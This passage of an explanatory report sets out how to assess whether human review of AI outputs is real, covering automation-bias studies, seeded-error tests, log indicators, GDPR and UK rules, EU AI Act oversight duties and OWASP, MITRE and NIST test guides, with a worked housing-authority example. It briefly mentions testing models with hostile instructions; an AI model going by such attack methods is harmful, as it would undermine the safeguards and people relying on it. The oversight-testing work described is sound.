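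People also miss errors when no AI is involved. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises trials in which scientific peer reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors or weaknesses that researchers had inserted into manuscripts, and training helped little. A low catch rate for AI errors may therefore reflect a weakness of reviewing in general.

The evidence conflicts on whether people are more likely to accept errors from AI than from a person. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave more than 1,300 Greek teachers a plainly wrong recommended mark. Silicon Canals reports that the recommendation came from either a colleague or an algorithm and was always five, when the fair mark was either eight or two. Teachers were more likely to accept an unfairly harsh mark if they thought it came from AI, according to Monash University's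 *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*. But *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review by José Daniel Sánchez (2026), describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice misled doctors about equally, whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert.

### Time, expertise and rare errors

Time pressure seems to make reviewers worse at catching AI errors. Beck and colleagues cite research showing that people stick more closely to an AI's suggestion when they have less time to decide. But more time isn't enough by itself, since the doctors in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per patient. It's also unclear how much time a proper check needs. Global Government Forum's *Scribe and prejudice?* reports that some social workers spend a few minutes checking an AI transcription, while others spend hours.

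Experienced reviewers are misled less often by wrong AI suggestions, but they still miss many errors. In a study that Sánchez reviews, researchers showed 27 radiologists invented suggestions, presented as the work of a new AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people's attitude to AI predicted their performance better than age or other demographic factors did, and sceptics caught more errors. Bonuses for accuracy made no consistent difference.

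An accurate tool can also make checking look like a waste of time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives an example in which checking every line of a short financial brief takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes ten hours (600 minutes). Checking every brief this way saves time overall only if more than 4.5% of them (27 ÷ 600) contain an error. If 1% do, skipping the check saves 27 minutes per brief and loses an average of six to missed errors.

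The researchers tested this on an AI reviewer, which did check more when they told it that errors were more common. This isn't direct evidence about people, but a busy repairs officer might well reason the same way. The officer would have an even stronger personal incentive to skip checks, because most of the harm from a missed asthma warning falls on the tenant.

Seeing several good outputs in a row may have a similar effect. Beck and colleagues cite evidence that people rely on a system more, and make more mistakes, if they see its strengths before its weaknesses. The first ten suggestions shown to the radiologists were all correct, so that the supposed AI would seem credible.

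Reviewers may find an AI's omissions especially hard to catch. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI failed to flag, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. These cancers were still visible in the images, but the lack of a prompt apparently made readers less likely to see them.

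Fox and colleagues' tests of AI judges showed that AI reviewers can miss omissions too. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions. But the physicians that Fox and colleagues mention did about as well on omissions as on other errors, so an assessor shouldn't assume in advance whether a reviewer will find omissions harder to catch.

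### Visible sources, first impressions and warnings

Showing reviewers the source beside the AI's output can backfire. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors answered questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources. The doctors judged whether each source supported the AI's answer and could then change their own.

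In 48 cases, the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. Doctors kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where no source seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did. The numbers are small and the comparison wasn't randomized, so doctors who already found the AI's answer tempting may have read its sources generously. Still, reviewers may stop checking once they see a plausible citation.

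This is probably less of a problem for summaries of a single document. A reviewer can find out what the tenant wrote by reading the tenant's email, whereas a medical textbook can be correct and still not apply to the patient.

Reviewers may do better if they form a view before seeing the output. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both doctors and laypeople deferred more to an AI recommendation if they saw it first. But the order may matter less for overall results. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors using AI outperformed those using conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. Asylum caseworkers could form their own view by noting the main facts from the transcript before opening the summary, but this would use up much of the time the summary is supposed to save.

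Warnings can work if they are specific to the case. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In their experiment, 72 doctors with AI training reviewed six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which were wrong. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's score on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic-light signal that the researchers derived from three other models' ratings. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

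The doctors got both cues together, so it's unclear which one helped. The trial didn't test a fixed banner saying that AI can make mistakes, which wouldn't show reviewers which cases to check. The traffic light could also be wrong. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine model judges whose errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent votes. A green light beside a wrong answer might make the reviewer less careful than having no light.

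### When AI support makes people more accurate

Human review of AI can still be useful despite the errors reviewers miss in these experiments. The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6% after seeing the AI's answers. They corrected 110 of their own wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. Of the 46 doctors, 37 improved and one got worse.

The best evidence comes from the MASAI trial, which Sánchez reviews. In real breast screening in Sweden, about 106,000 women had their mammograms read with or without AI support. Readers with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44% less reading. Cancers found between screenings, which would suggest missed cases, were no more common with AI.

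The study of 27 radiologists had much more discouraging results than MASAI for the same kind of work, mainly because it measured what happens when the AI's advice is wrong. Its invented AI was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, far more often than systems in clinical use. MASAI measured the overall effect of a tool that is usually right, so both results can be true.

Results outside medicine are also encouraging. *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found that people checking whether cases met legal requirements were 5.6% more accurate and 25.9% faster with an AI assistant that cited its sources. But in one trial that Sánchez cites, doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

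People also reject good advice. Even when every suggestion was correct, the Los Angeles caseworkers got only 65% of the hard questions right, though this was well above the 22% they got right alone. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that participants made less effort when the AI was confident but also gave its predictions too little weight.

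A wrong decision that matches a wrong AI suggestion isn't always caused by the AI, either. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 doctors conduct 260 simulated consultations. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, 55.8% of first diagnoses matched it if the doctor had seen it, and 38.8% matched it if the doctor hadn't. The difference could be due to chance. An assessor who counted every match as automation bias would have blamed the AI for many mistakes that doctors make anyway.

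A good average is little help to a tenant whose summary contains an error. That tenant depends on the reviewers' catch rate, which an organisation can measure for itself.

### Running a seeded-error test on live work

Suppose the housing association's officers review 300 AI summaries a week. The assessor could run the test as follows:

1. **Collect realistic errors.** The best ones are mistakes the tool has really made, taken from complaints, past corrections and rejected test output. They should include fabrications, omissions and overstated certainty, and each should be serious enough to change the visit a tenant gets.
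2. **Build the test cases.** Each consists of an email and a summary with one planted error. Invented tenants or disguised old requests are safer than live ones, because nobody is waiting for a repair. The officer must be able to open the email in the usual way.
3. **Keep a sealed list.** For every case, the assessor writes down the planted error, the correct version and what would count as a catch.
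4. **Tell only the managers who need to know.** These are the people who control the queue and the bookings. Reviewers shouldn't know which cases are planted or when they will arrive.
5. **Seed at a low rate.** At 2%, the officers would see six planted cases a week, spread over different days and reviewers. In experiments where a third or half of the output is wrong, people may become suspicious of all of it.
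6. **Intercept every planted case.** The software holds it after the officer's approval and before any booking, letter or payment. Each day someone checks that every case released is either still in the queue or safely held. The assessor should try this out with harmless cases first and stop the test if one gets through.
7. **Count the catches by type.** An officer who corrects a spelling mistake but leaves the planted error has not caught it.

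After ten weeks the results might look like this:

| Planted error | Cases | Caught | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 20 | 13 | 65% |
| Omission | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| Overstated certainty | 20 | 7 | 35% |
| All | 60 | 24 | 40% |

With only 20 cases of each kind, the true catch rate could be from about 6% to 44% for omissions and from about 41% to 85% for fabrications. The gap is still unlikely to be due to chance. It is also the most useful finding, and an assessor who reported only the 40% figure would have missed it.

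The next step is to check whether officers opened the emails in the 16 cases where they missed the omission. If they didn't, they may need more time or a screen that shows the email first. If they opened the emails and still missed the asthma, a short list of things to look for would probably help more.

The assessor should also count how often officers wrongly change sound summaries. An officer who rejected every summary would have a catch rate of 100% but be no use as a reviewer. Litvak's experiment didn't measure these false alarms.

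Organisations can test reviewers away from real work if they can't reliably intercept planted cases or, like a hospital handling live drug orders, shouldn't experiment with real ones. *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, a registered experiment, tests HR and finance professionals this way. They review documents containing seeded errors and state how confident they are in signing them off. Reviewers who know they are in a test will probably take more care, so the result is best read as an upper limit on their everyday catch rate.

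### Fairness to staff, and errors that are too easy or too hard

A seeded-error test deceives the people who take part. The organisation can soften this by consulting staff representatives beforehand and announcing that such tests happen from time to time, without giving dates. It should also agree not to discipline anyone over the results, because reviewers may start changing good summaries as a precaution if managers use the test to punish people. Results should be reported by team, though this won't protect anyone's identity in a team of two. Afterwards, reviewers should see the errors they missed.

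The organisation also has to decide in advance what it will do about a bad result. If managers learn that officers miss most omissions, they can't reasonably let the same process run for another year while they write a report.

Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. If an email is about a boiler and its summary mentions an electric heater, the error is easy to question, while a changed digit in a date may be harder to spot than any error the tool would make on its own. Litvak acknowledges not knowing how the 100 planted errors compare with errors in real papers.

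There are two ways to check whether planted errors resemble natural ones. One is to give a colleague a mixture of both and ask which are which. If the colleague does little better than guessing, the planted errors are at least realistic. The other is to compare catch rates. Someone independent takes a random sample of the tool's original summaries, finds the natural errors by reading the emails, and checks which ones officers fixed before approval. If officers fixed 11 of 30 natural errors (37%) and 24 of 60 planted ones (40%), the planted errors were probably about as hard to catch as natural ones. If they fixed only 3 of the 30, the planted errors were too easy, and the 40% overstates how often officers catch natural errors.

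### Signs of nominal review in the logs

Logs are cheaper than a seeded-error test, carry no risk to tenants and can show the assessor where to look.

| Indicator | Why it is suspicious | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Approval takes less time than reading | Nobody could have compared the summary with the source | The officer read the email earlier and approved a batch at the end of the day |
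| Almost no edits | Officers may be accepting everything | The output may be good, or officers may discard bad summaries and start again |
| Source documents never opened | The officer had nothing to check against | The officer read the email in an inbox, a preview pane or on paper |
| One reviewer approves hundreds a day | There isn't enough time for each case | Several people share a login, or most cases are very simple |

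An officer who approves 400 summaries in a seven-hour day has 63 seconds for each, even without a break. At 240 words a minute, a 300-word email alone takes 75 seconds to read. Median review times are safer to use than averages, because one record left open over lunch can make a whole day's reviews look careful. The assessor can also check whether approval takes longer for longer emails. If a 600-word email takes no more time than a 60-word one, the officer probably isn't reading either of them closely.

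Edit rates are the hardest of these to interpret. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in pilots of AI-drafted replies to patients, clinicians nearly always had to edit the draft before sending it. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that editing such replies may take doctors longer than writing their own. An edit rate near zero would therefore be unusual for a clinic using a similar tool. But many of the pilots used GPT-4, and drafts from newer models may need less correction.

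Staff may also choose which drafts to use. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the audit logs of 75 health professionals in New York and found that they used AI drafts only 19.4% of the time. If they used only the good drafts, which would need few edits, the low edit rate would be a sign of careful selection. The assessor should count discarded drafts along with edited ones.

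Sánchez proposes monitoring how often clinicians disagree with AI, but says the idea still needs testing. An assessor can partly test it by comparing the share of planted errors caught by officers who approve quickly and by those who approve slowly. If the quick officers catch as large a share, they may just be good at the job.

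## What laws and test guides count as human review

If a seeded-error test shows that repairs officers catch 40% of planted errors, the assessor needs a standard to judge that figure against. None of the laws and guides discussed below sets a minimum catch rate, and neither did the judge in the NEH case, who ruled on constitutional grounds. Data protection law and the EU's AI Act deal mostly with the reviewer, including what they knew and whether they could change the result, while the published test guides deal mostly with the software. An organisation can therefore satisfy a guide and still fall short of the law.

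### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent.

An organisation could try to avoid the word "solely" by putting a person at the end of the process. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made that harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant, whom the court calls OQ. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

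The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would have been a gap in the law, because SCHUFA, which knew how the score worked, said it hadn't decided anything, and the lender that made the decision couldn't explain the score.

According to TLT's *SCHUFA case*, a law firm's summary, the court's evidence of reliance was that banks rejected applicants with poor scores "in almost all cases". As Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, points out, the court took this description from the German court that had referred the case and didn't investigate it itself. In another case, someone would have to establish how strongly the decision-maker relied on the output.

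Legal reliance is easier to show than poor review. Officers agreed with VioGén 95% of the time, which left open whether they had checked anything. In SCHUFA, a similar pattern was enough to show strong reliance, whether or not the scores were right. An assessor should therefore report a high agreement rate to the organisation's lawyers, even if it proves little about the quality of review.

### Does the reasoning cover a generated summary?

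The judgment was about a number, and it's unclear how far its reasoning extends to text. Lölfing and Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, read it as covering steps that come before the formal decision. A summary is such a step, and it can determine the outcome as much as a score can. If the housing association's model leaves the asthma out of its summary and the officer reads nothing else, the family will probably get the ten-day slot. It would also be odd if an organisation could avoid Article 22 by having its model produce a paragraph instead of a number.

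But a credit score evaluates a person, while a summary may only repeat what someone wrote. A low score also points towards refusal. A summary of a boiler email has nothing equivalent to a low score, so it's hard to say what following it "in almost all cases" would mean. The gap in the law is also smaller when one organisation both runs the model and makes the decision, because that organisation can't send the tenant to another company for an explanation.

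The association's urgency label is probably close enough to a score, because it is an evaluation, it points to one of two visits, and an assessor can count how often officers follow it. The summary is a harder case, and the argument for including it is strongest when reviewers see nothing else. The barristers who advised on the Home Office's asylum tools had a similar difficulty, because they knew little about how caseworkers used the tools' summaries.

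An assessor can use closed cases to measure how much officers rely on a summary. The assessor takes 20 old repair requests in which one fact determined the priority and prepares two summaries of each, one with the fact and one without. Half the officers get each version, and all of them can open the original email. If the officers' choices change with the summary, they are relying heavily on it. If the choices stay the same, the officers are probably reading the emails.

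### The UK test of "meaningful human involvement"

CJEU judgments from after 2020 don't bind UK courts, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. According to Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply retroactively. They replaced a general ban that had narrow exceptions with a more permissive system based on safeguards.

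Under the new definition, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Data Protection Act sections titled *Automated individual decision-making* (2018) now contain the same definition for law enforcement.

The ICO, which enforces these rules, explains the definition in its draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, updated on 31 March 2026. The guidance lists five things a reviewer should do or have, and an assessor can request evidence of each.

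| ICO criterion | Evidence at the housing association |
|---|---|
| Reviews the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome | Timestamps showing approval before the booking |
| Is able to influence the outcome | Visits that changed after an officer disagreed with the label |
| Has discretion and authority to alter the decision | Override rights, and targets that don't punish officers for using them |
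| Has the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks | Training records, and results of a seeded-error test |
| Takes the relevant data and factors into account | Emails opened, and reasons that cite facts missing from the summary |

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision about a person, and the organisation should record how the reviewer was involved. Occasional spot checks aren't enough. If software books repairs by itself and a manager checks 30 of the week's 300 cases, the other 270 have had no meaningful human involvement. The 30 don't count either if the manager checks them only after the contractor has visited.

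The last criterion leaves some room for argument because the ICO refers to the data and factors "on which the decision was based". An officer who read only the summary could claim to have considered everything the decision was based on, because the summary left out the asthma. "Relevant" data should surely include the tenant's email, but the final guidance would be clearer if it required reviewers to look at the source.

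In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and an HR manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement, which shows how little detail can pass as review. An assessor would also want to know whether the manager could have found out that the clock was wrong or that the employee had permission to start late.

Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) quotes the ICO's view that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and "cannot demonstrate they have genuinely assessed" its outputs. An organisation whose reviewers almost always agree with the system therefore needs records of what they looked at. The ICO also wanted reviewers to be confident that nobody would penalise them for overriding the system, which staff working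 to Robodebt's targets would have had reason to doubt.

These criteria seem hard to meet in practice. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The ICO has also said that employers will need more safeguards in recruitment than its evidence suggests they have, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*.

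### What follows from failing the UK test

Nominal review isn't automatically unlawful in the UK. If a nominally reviewed decision is significant, the organisation must tell people about it, let them make representations, provide human intervention on request and let them contest the result. An organisation that believes its staff make the decisions may have none of these safeguards in place, so assessors who find nominal review often find missing safeguards too.

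Allocating a repair slot could count as a significant decision under the ICO's guidance, which lists health and access to essential services among the things to consider. The ICO also warns that a decision with little effect on most people can be significant for someone at risk, such as a child. Ten days without heating could be significant for a boy with asthma. If an organisation can't reliably tell which people a decision will affect seriously, the ICO wants the safeguards to apply to everyone.

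The son's asthma is another difficulty because data protection law treats health information as special category data. A solely automated significant decision based even partly on such data needs explicit consent, or a contractual or legal basis combined with a substantial public interest condition. The association could avoid this by keeping health details away from the model, but every summary would then omit them, and that omission causes the harm, so it would be better to have an officer read the email.

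All of this relies on a draft, the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, which will inform a statutory code of practice on AI that the ICO has yet to develop. An assessor should record which version of the guidance they used.

### Oversight duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, and override or stop it. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months, which would help an assessor.

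Neither duty applies yet. The EU postponed both in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the original deadline. According to the National Law Review, they will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027. These include systems used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. For AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). Until the relevant date, an assessor can use the two articles as a benchmark but can't report a breach of them. The separate duty to support staff's AI literacy (their understanding of the AI they use) already applies.

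Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal, because reviewers who know about the bias can still be misled by it. A training certificate shows only that a reviewer has heard of the problem. Flawed recommendations misled the doctors in Pakistan despite their training.

Some summary tools may also be exempt from the high-risk rules. Article 6 of the AI Act exempts a system that only performs a "preparatory task" for an assessment, unless the system profiles people. A supplier could argue that summarising a file is a preparatory task. Under SCHUFA, a preparatory step can itself be the decision if others rely on it strongly enough. A tool could therefore fall outside the AI Act's oversight duties and still raise a problem under Article 22 of the GDPR. An assessor who is told that a tool is exempt should ask for the supplier's written reasoning and compare it with how staff use the tool.

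### Security guides and what they mean by validation

Some guides that seem relevant are about a different problem. *CWE-1426*, "Improper Validation of Generative AI Output", is an entry in a catalogue of software weaknesses maintained by MITRE, a US non-profit. It describes software that doesn't check whether a model's output fits the intended "security, content, or privacy policy". In the one real example listed, a chat program checked what users typed but not what the model returned, which left the program open to malicious scripts.

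Testers look for CWE-1426 by attacking the model with hostile instructions and reviewing the software's design. A summary that omits a child's asthma would pass, because it contains nothing dangerous to the software. If the association wrote a content policy requiring summaries to include health conditions, the definition might cover the omission. But MITRE discourages people from using the entry to classify real vulnerabilities, partly because they often misinterpret it. An assessor who cites it as proof that nobody read the emails would be misinterpreting it.

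*LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, from the software security non-profit OWASP, is about checking AI output before it reaches other software, which it distinguishes from relying too much on the output's accuracy. An older OWASP entry, *LLM09*, covered over-reliance and called for rigorous review. Its replacement, *LLM09:2025 Misinformation*, recommends connecting the model to trusted information, training it further, and encouraging users to compare its output with trusted external sources. This advice is sensible, but most of it is for people building a tool, and an organisation could follow all of it without knowing how many errors its reviewers miss.

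### An OWASP over-reliance test, step by step

OWASP's *AI Testing Guide*, published on 26 November 2025, is closer to what an assessor needs. It lists auditors among its intended users and covers the overall trustworthiness of AI systems, not only their security. Its 32 tests include one for hallucinations and one for over-reliance on AI.

*owasp-ai-testing*, by the developer mastepanoski, adapts OWASP's guide into instructions for AI agents. It divides the over-reliance test into five steps, though its wording may differ from OWASP's. The housing association might pass them as follows.

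| Step | What the association could show | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Look for signs of confidence or uncertainty on the screen | A percentage beside each urgency label | Whether labels marked 90% are right 90% of the time |
| Check for disclaimers | A banner saying that AI can make mistakes | Whether officers still notice it |
| Test whether the tool prompts users to verify critical output | A box to tick: "I have compared this with the email" | Whether officers tick it without opening the email |
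| Assess the human step in high-stakes decisions | An approval button that comes before any booking | Whether officers catch errors before pressing it |
| Review the guidance for users | A two-page guide on the staff intranet | Whether officers have time to follow it |

The association could pass every step even if its officers caught only one omission in five. The test is still worth running because it is quick and can reveal real weaknesses, such as a tool that books visits with no human step or presents a guess as a certainty. A pass shows only that the conditions for checking exist, so the assessor should follow it with a seeded-error test.

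Mastepanoski's version of the hallucination test has a different gap, because it doesn't compare a summary with its source document or look for missing facts. The tester asks about obscure facts, requests citations and checks that they exist, and compares the model's confidence with its accuracy. These steps suit a chatbot that answers from memory, such as the one that invented the West Ham match. For a summary tool, the assessor would need to add claim tracing and the required-item test.

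### Guides that do test the reviewer

A few guides come closer to testing people. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* mostly covers simulated attacks and leaves separate tests to check whether a model does its job correctly. But for AI agents, which take actions by themselves, it also recommends testing whether urgent wording, confusion or "approval fatigue" can get an action past a human check that normally works.

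The association could adapt this by planting the same kinds of error at the start of a shift and again after an officer has approved 200 summaries. If officers catch 50% of the errors at the start but 20% later, they can find the errors but have too much to approve.

The same guide has several rules that suit any test of generated output. Testers should use the same model version, prompts and settings as the live system, run each test several times, and report how often it fails instead of a single pass or fail. They should confirm that a control works under normal conditions before stress-testing it. They should list what they didn't test, because gaps in coverage are findings too. The Home Office's asylum evaluation would have been more useful if it had stated that nobody had tested how caseworkers respond to a faulty summary.

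Australian government agencies have a broader duty under *Statement 27* of the country's technical standard for government AI, which requires them to test "controllability" to verify human oversight and control. An agency might check that an override button works, or find out whether staff press it when they should. Those tests would produce different evidence, so an assessor who reads "controllability tested" should ask which one the agency ran.

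The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary Generative AI Profile in July 2024. It lists 12 risks, including "confabulation", its term for fabrication, and "human-AI configuration", which covers the ways people and systems can work badly together. *Expanded Vocabulary Research* (2026), a set of research notes on the profile, finds that NIST's recommended actions address automation bias and over-reliance. The profile is useful for checking whether an organisation has considered these risks, but an entry in a risk register is only a policy document.

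### Language models in plants and power grids

All of these instruments allow a model to contribute to a decision with the right checks. Some governments want a firmer limit for operational technology, the systems that run factories, waterworks and power grids. In December 2025, cyber security agencies from the US, Australia and several other countries published joint guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. They advise that language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions in these settings. They also want people to remain responsible for safety, and plants to be able to fail safely if the AI goes wrong.

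This is easy to apply when a model controls a valve, but harder when an engineer reads a model's summary of the night's alarms and decides to keep a pump running. The engineer made the decision, but if the summary left out a pressure warning and the engineer checked nothing else, the model in effect made a safety decision. An assessor can remove the summary in an exercise and see whether the engineer can reach a safe decision from the instruments alone. If the engineer can't, the plant depends on the model more than its procedures suggest.

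### The instruments compared

| Instrument | What counts as review | Evidence of compliance | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with SCHUFA | A decision that doesn't draw strongly on the automated output | Decisions that depart from the output, with reasons | Whether the reviewer catches errors, and whether summaries are covered at all |
| UK "meaningful human involvement" | Active involvement by someone able to change the result before it takes effect | A record for each decision, overrides and training | How many errors a reviewer may miss |
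| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Oversight by competent people who can override the system and know about automation bias | Design documents, named overseers and logs | Whether knowing about the bias reduces it |
| OWASP's over-reliance test | A human step, with warnings and prompts to verify | Screens, settings and user guidance | What people do when the output is wrong |
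| MITRE's CWE-1426 | Checks that output fits a security, content or privacy policy | Attack tests and a design review | Whether a harmless-looking summary is true or complete |
| NIST's Generative AI Profile | Management of over-reliance as a risk | A risk register with actions and owners | Whether the actions work |
| Operational technology guidance | People keep responsibility for safety decisions | Limits on the model's role, and failsafe tests | How far a summary shapes the engineer's decision |

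## A worked assessment from first interview to finding

Larkmoor is an invented English housing authority, and all its figures are invented too. Its tenants send in 12,000 repair reports a year, and an AI tool summarises each one. Repairs officers set the urgency from the summary, and software schedules low-urgency jobs automatically. Real landlords can already buy something similar. Loc (2026), in *AI phone system handles tenant repairs for housing providers*, describes a service that takes out-of-hours repair calls, gives safety advice and forwards reports to on-call teams within seconds.

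Larkmoor's board has asked an assessor to find out whether the summaries lead to wrong decisions.

### Mapping the decision chain

The first interview is with the head of repairs, who says that officers check everything. The assessor then sits beside an officer for an hour. Each case opens on the summary, with the tenant's full report behind a link, and the officer opens the link in three of the first ten cases. The chain looks like this:

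tenant's report → AI summary → officer's urgency rating → urgent visit or automatic booking

Officers choose between three ratings based on Awaab's Law, which sets repair deadlines for social landlords in England and is named after a two-year-old who died in 2020 after living with damp and mould. Since 30 November 2026 it has covered more hazards, including heating failures, according to the housing ministry's *Safer social homes with stronger Awaab’s Law protections* (MHCLG, 2026). Landlords must make an emergency safe within 24 hours. They must investigate other significant hazards within 10 working days and do any urgent safety work within five working days after that. Larkmoor rates everything else as low urgency, and the software books the first free slot, often four weeks away.

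Officers rate 8,400 of the 12,000 reports (70%) as low. An emergency rating leads to a phone call, in which the tenant can correct a mistake. After a low rating, nobody looks at the case again until the contractor arrives.

### Finding the uses that nobody mentioned

Larkmoor's register of AI systems lists only the summary tool, but a register can miss a lot, as a case from the Australian state of Victoria shows. According to the state information commissioner's *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (OVIC, 2024), the worker used ChatGPT to draft a report for a children's court. The report praised the parents for providing "age-appropriate toys", although one of the toys, a doll, was part of the evidence that the child was at risk. The worker's manager approved the report, and a lawyer in the department noticed the odd language about a week later.

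The department then looked for other cases. Its web logs showed that nearly 900 staff, almost 13% of the workforce, had visited ChatGPT's site within six months, but not what they had typed. It emerged in interviews that the worker's colleagues had known about the habit for three or four months. Senior staff reread 796 of the unit's cases and found signs of possible AI use in 100. They sometimes disagreed, because a shallow or oddly worded passage could have come from ChatGPT or from poor practice. Writing style can help an assessor choose which passages to check, but it's weak evidence that AI wrote them.

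Larkmoor's web logs show that two damp surveyors visit a chatbot most days. In separate interviews, both say they paste in rough inspection notes and have the chatbot write the letter telling the tenant what they found. The landlord has three working days to send that letter, so a quick draft is appealing. The assessor adds the letters to the map and sets aside a sample for claim tracing.

### Ranking the decisions by harm

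The assessor can't test everything equally. The GAO's standards call for more and better evidence when the risk of a wrong conclusion is greater, so it helps to rank the decisions first.

| Decision | What a wrong output could do | When someone would notice |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Officer gives a real hazard the low rating | A child with asthma stays in a cold flat, or a family breathes carbon monoxide | When the contractor comes, perhaps four weeks later |
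| 2. Surveyor sends a letter that misdescribes the damp | The tenant doesn't know that there is anything to challenge | Possibly never |
| 3. Officer treats a minor fault as an emergency | A contractor makes a wasted trip | The same day |

Most of the testing goes into the low ratings, because a rating that is too low could lead to an asthma attack, which Larkmoor can't undo. A rating that is too high could waste a trip, but Larkmoor can absorb that cost.

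The assessor also has to define a serious error before anyone opens a summary, because it's tempting to adjust the definition after seeing the results. At Larkmoor, a serious error is a fault that would lead a competent officer to rate a hazard lower than the full report justifies. The right rating is the one a "reasonable landlord" would choose, the legal test described in MHCLG's triage guidance, *Awaab’s Law* (2026).

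In the guidance's examples, damp throughout a home is an emergency if it has affected a young girl's asthma, and a significant hazard if the residents are two adults with no reported vulnerability. A summary that leaves out the girl's asthma could therefore extend the deadline from 24 hours to 15 working days. MHCLG gives no thresholds for temperature or the amount of mould, so some ratings will remain open to argument.

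A smaller group of errors counts as grave. These could kill someone within days, for example by leaving out a sign of carbon monoxide.

### The evidence request

The assessor asks for eight kinds of record covering the past year.

| Record | What it can prove | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, with dates | Whether Larkmoor told the model to include health and children | That the model did so |
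| Model versions | Whether a test of one version applies to a given summary | Which version is safer |
| Input and output logs | What text the model received and what it wrote | That anyone read either |
| Edit histories | Who corrected a summary, and when | Why nobody corrected the others |
| Approval times | That an officer decided too quickly to have read the report at that point | That a slower officer did read it |
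| Overrides | That officers changed a rating or booking, and that the visit changed too | That they noticed every wrong one |
| Complaints | Harm that tenants noticed | The total harm, since few tenants know why they waited |
| Incident records | What managers knew about past failures and what they did | Failures that nobody recorded |

According to the GAO, auditors who rely on an organisation's own data should find out what its officials did to make sure the data were reliable. They should also consider whether computer records are complete. Larkmoor's log holds 11,700 summaries, but its repairs system holds 12,000 reports. The 300 missing summaries all date from nine days in February, just after the supplier changed the model. A sample drawn from the log would have missed the new version's first days. The case files still contain the missing summaries, so the assessor draws the sample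 from the repairs system instead.

Missing records can be a weakness in themselves. *Awaab's Law Phase 2*, by the law firm Bevan Brittan, notes that the official guidance encourages landlords to keep accurate records of how they reached their decisions.

### A random sample of 300

A random number generator picks 300 of the 12,000 reports. The GAO notes that this kind of statistical sampling generally gives stronger evidence than other methods when the sample has to represent the whole.

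The authority test has already shown that officers can change any rating, and the input coverage test has shown that the model receives the full reports. Only the summaries still need checking. Two experienced surveyors from another landlord decide the right rating from each report, then apply the required-item test and the hedge comparison test to the report's summary.

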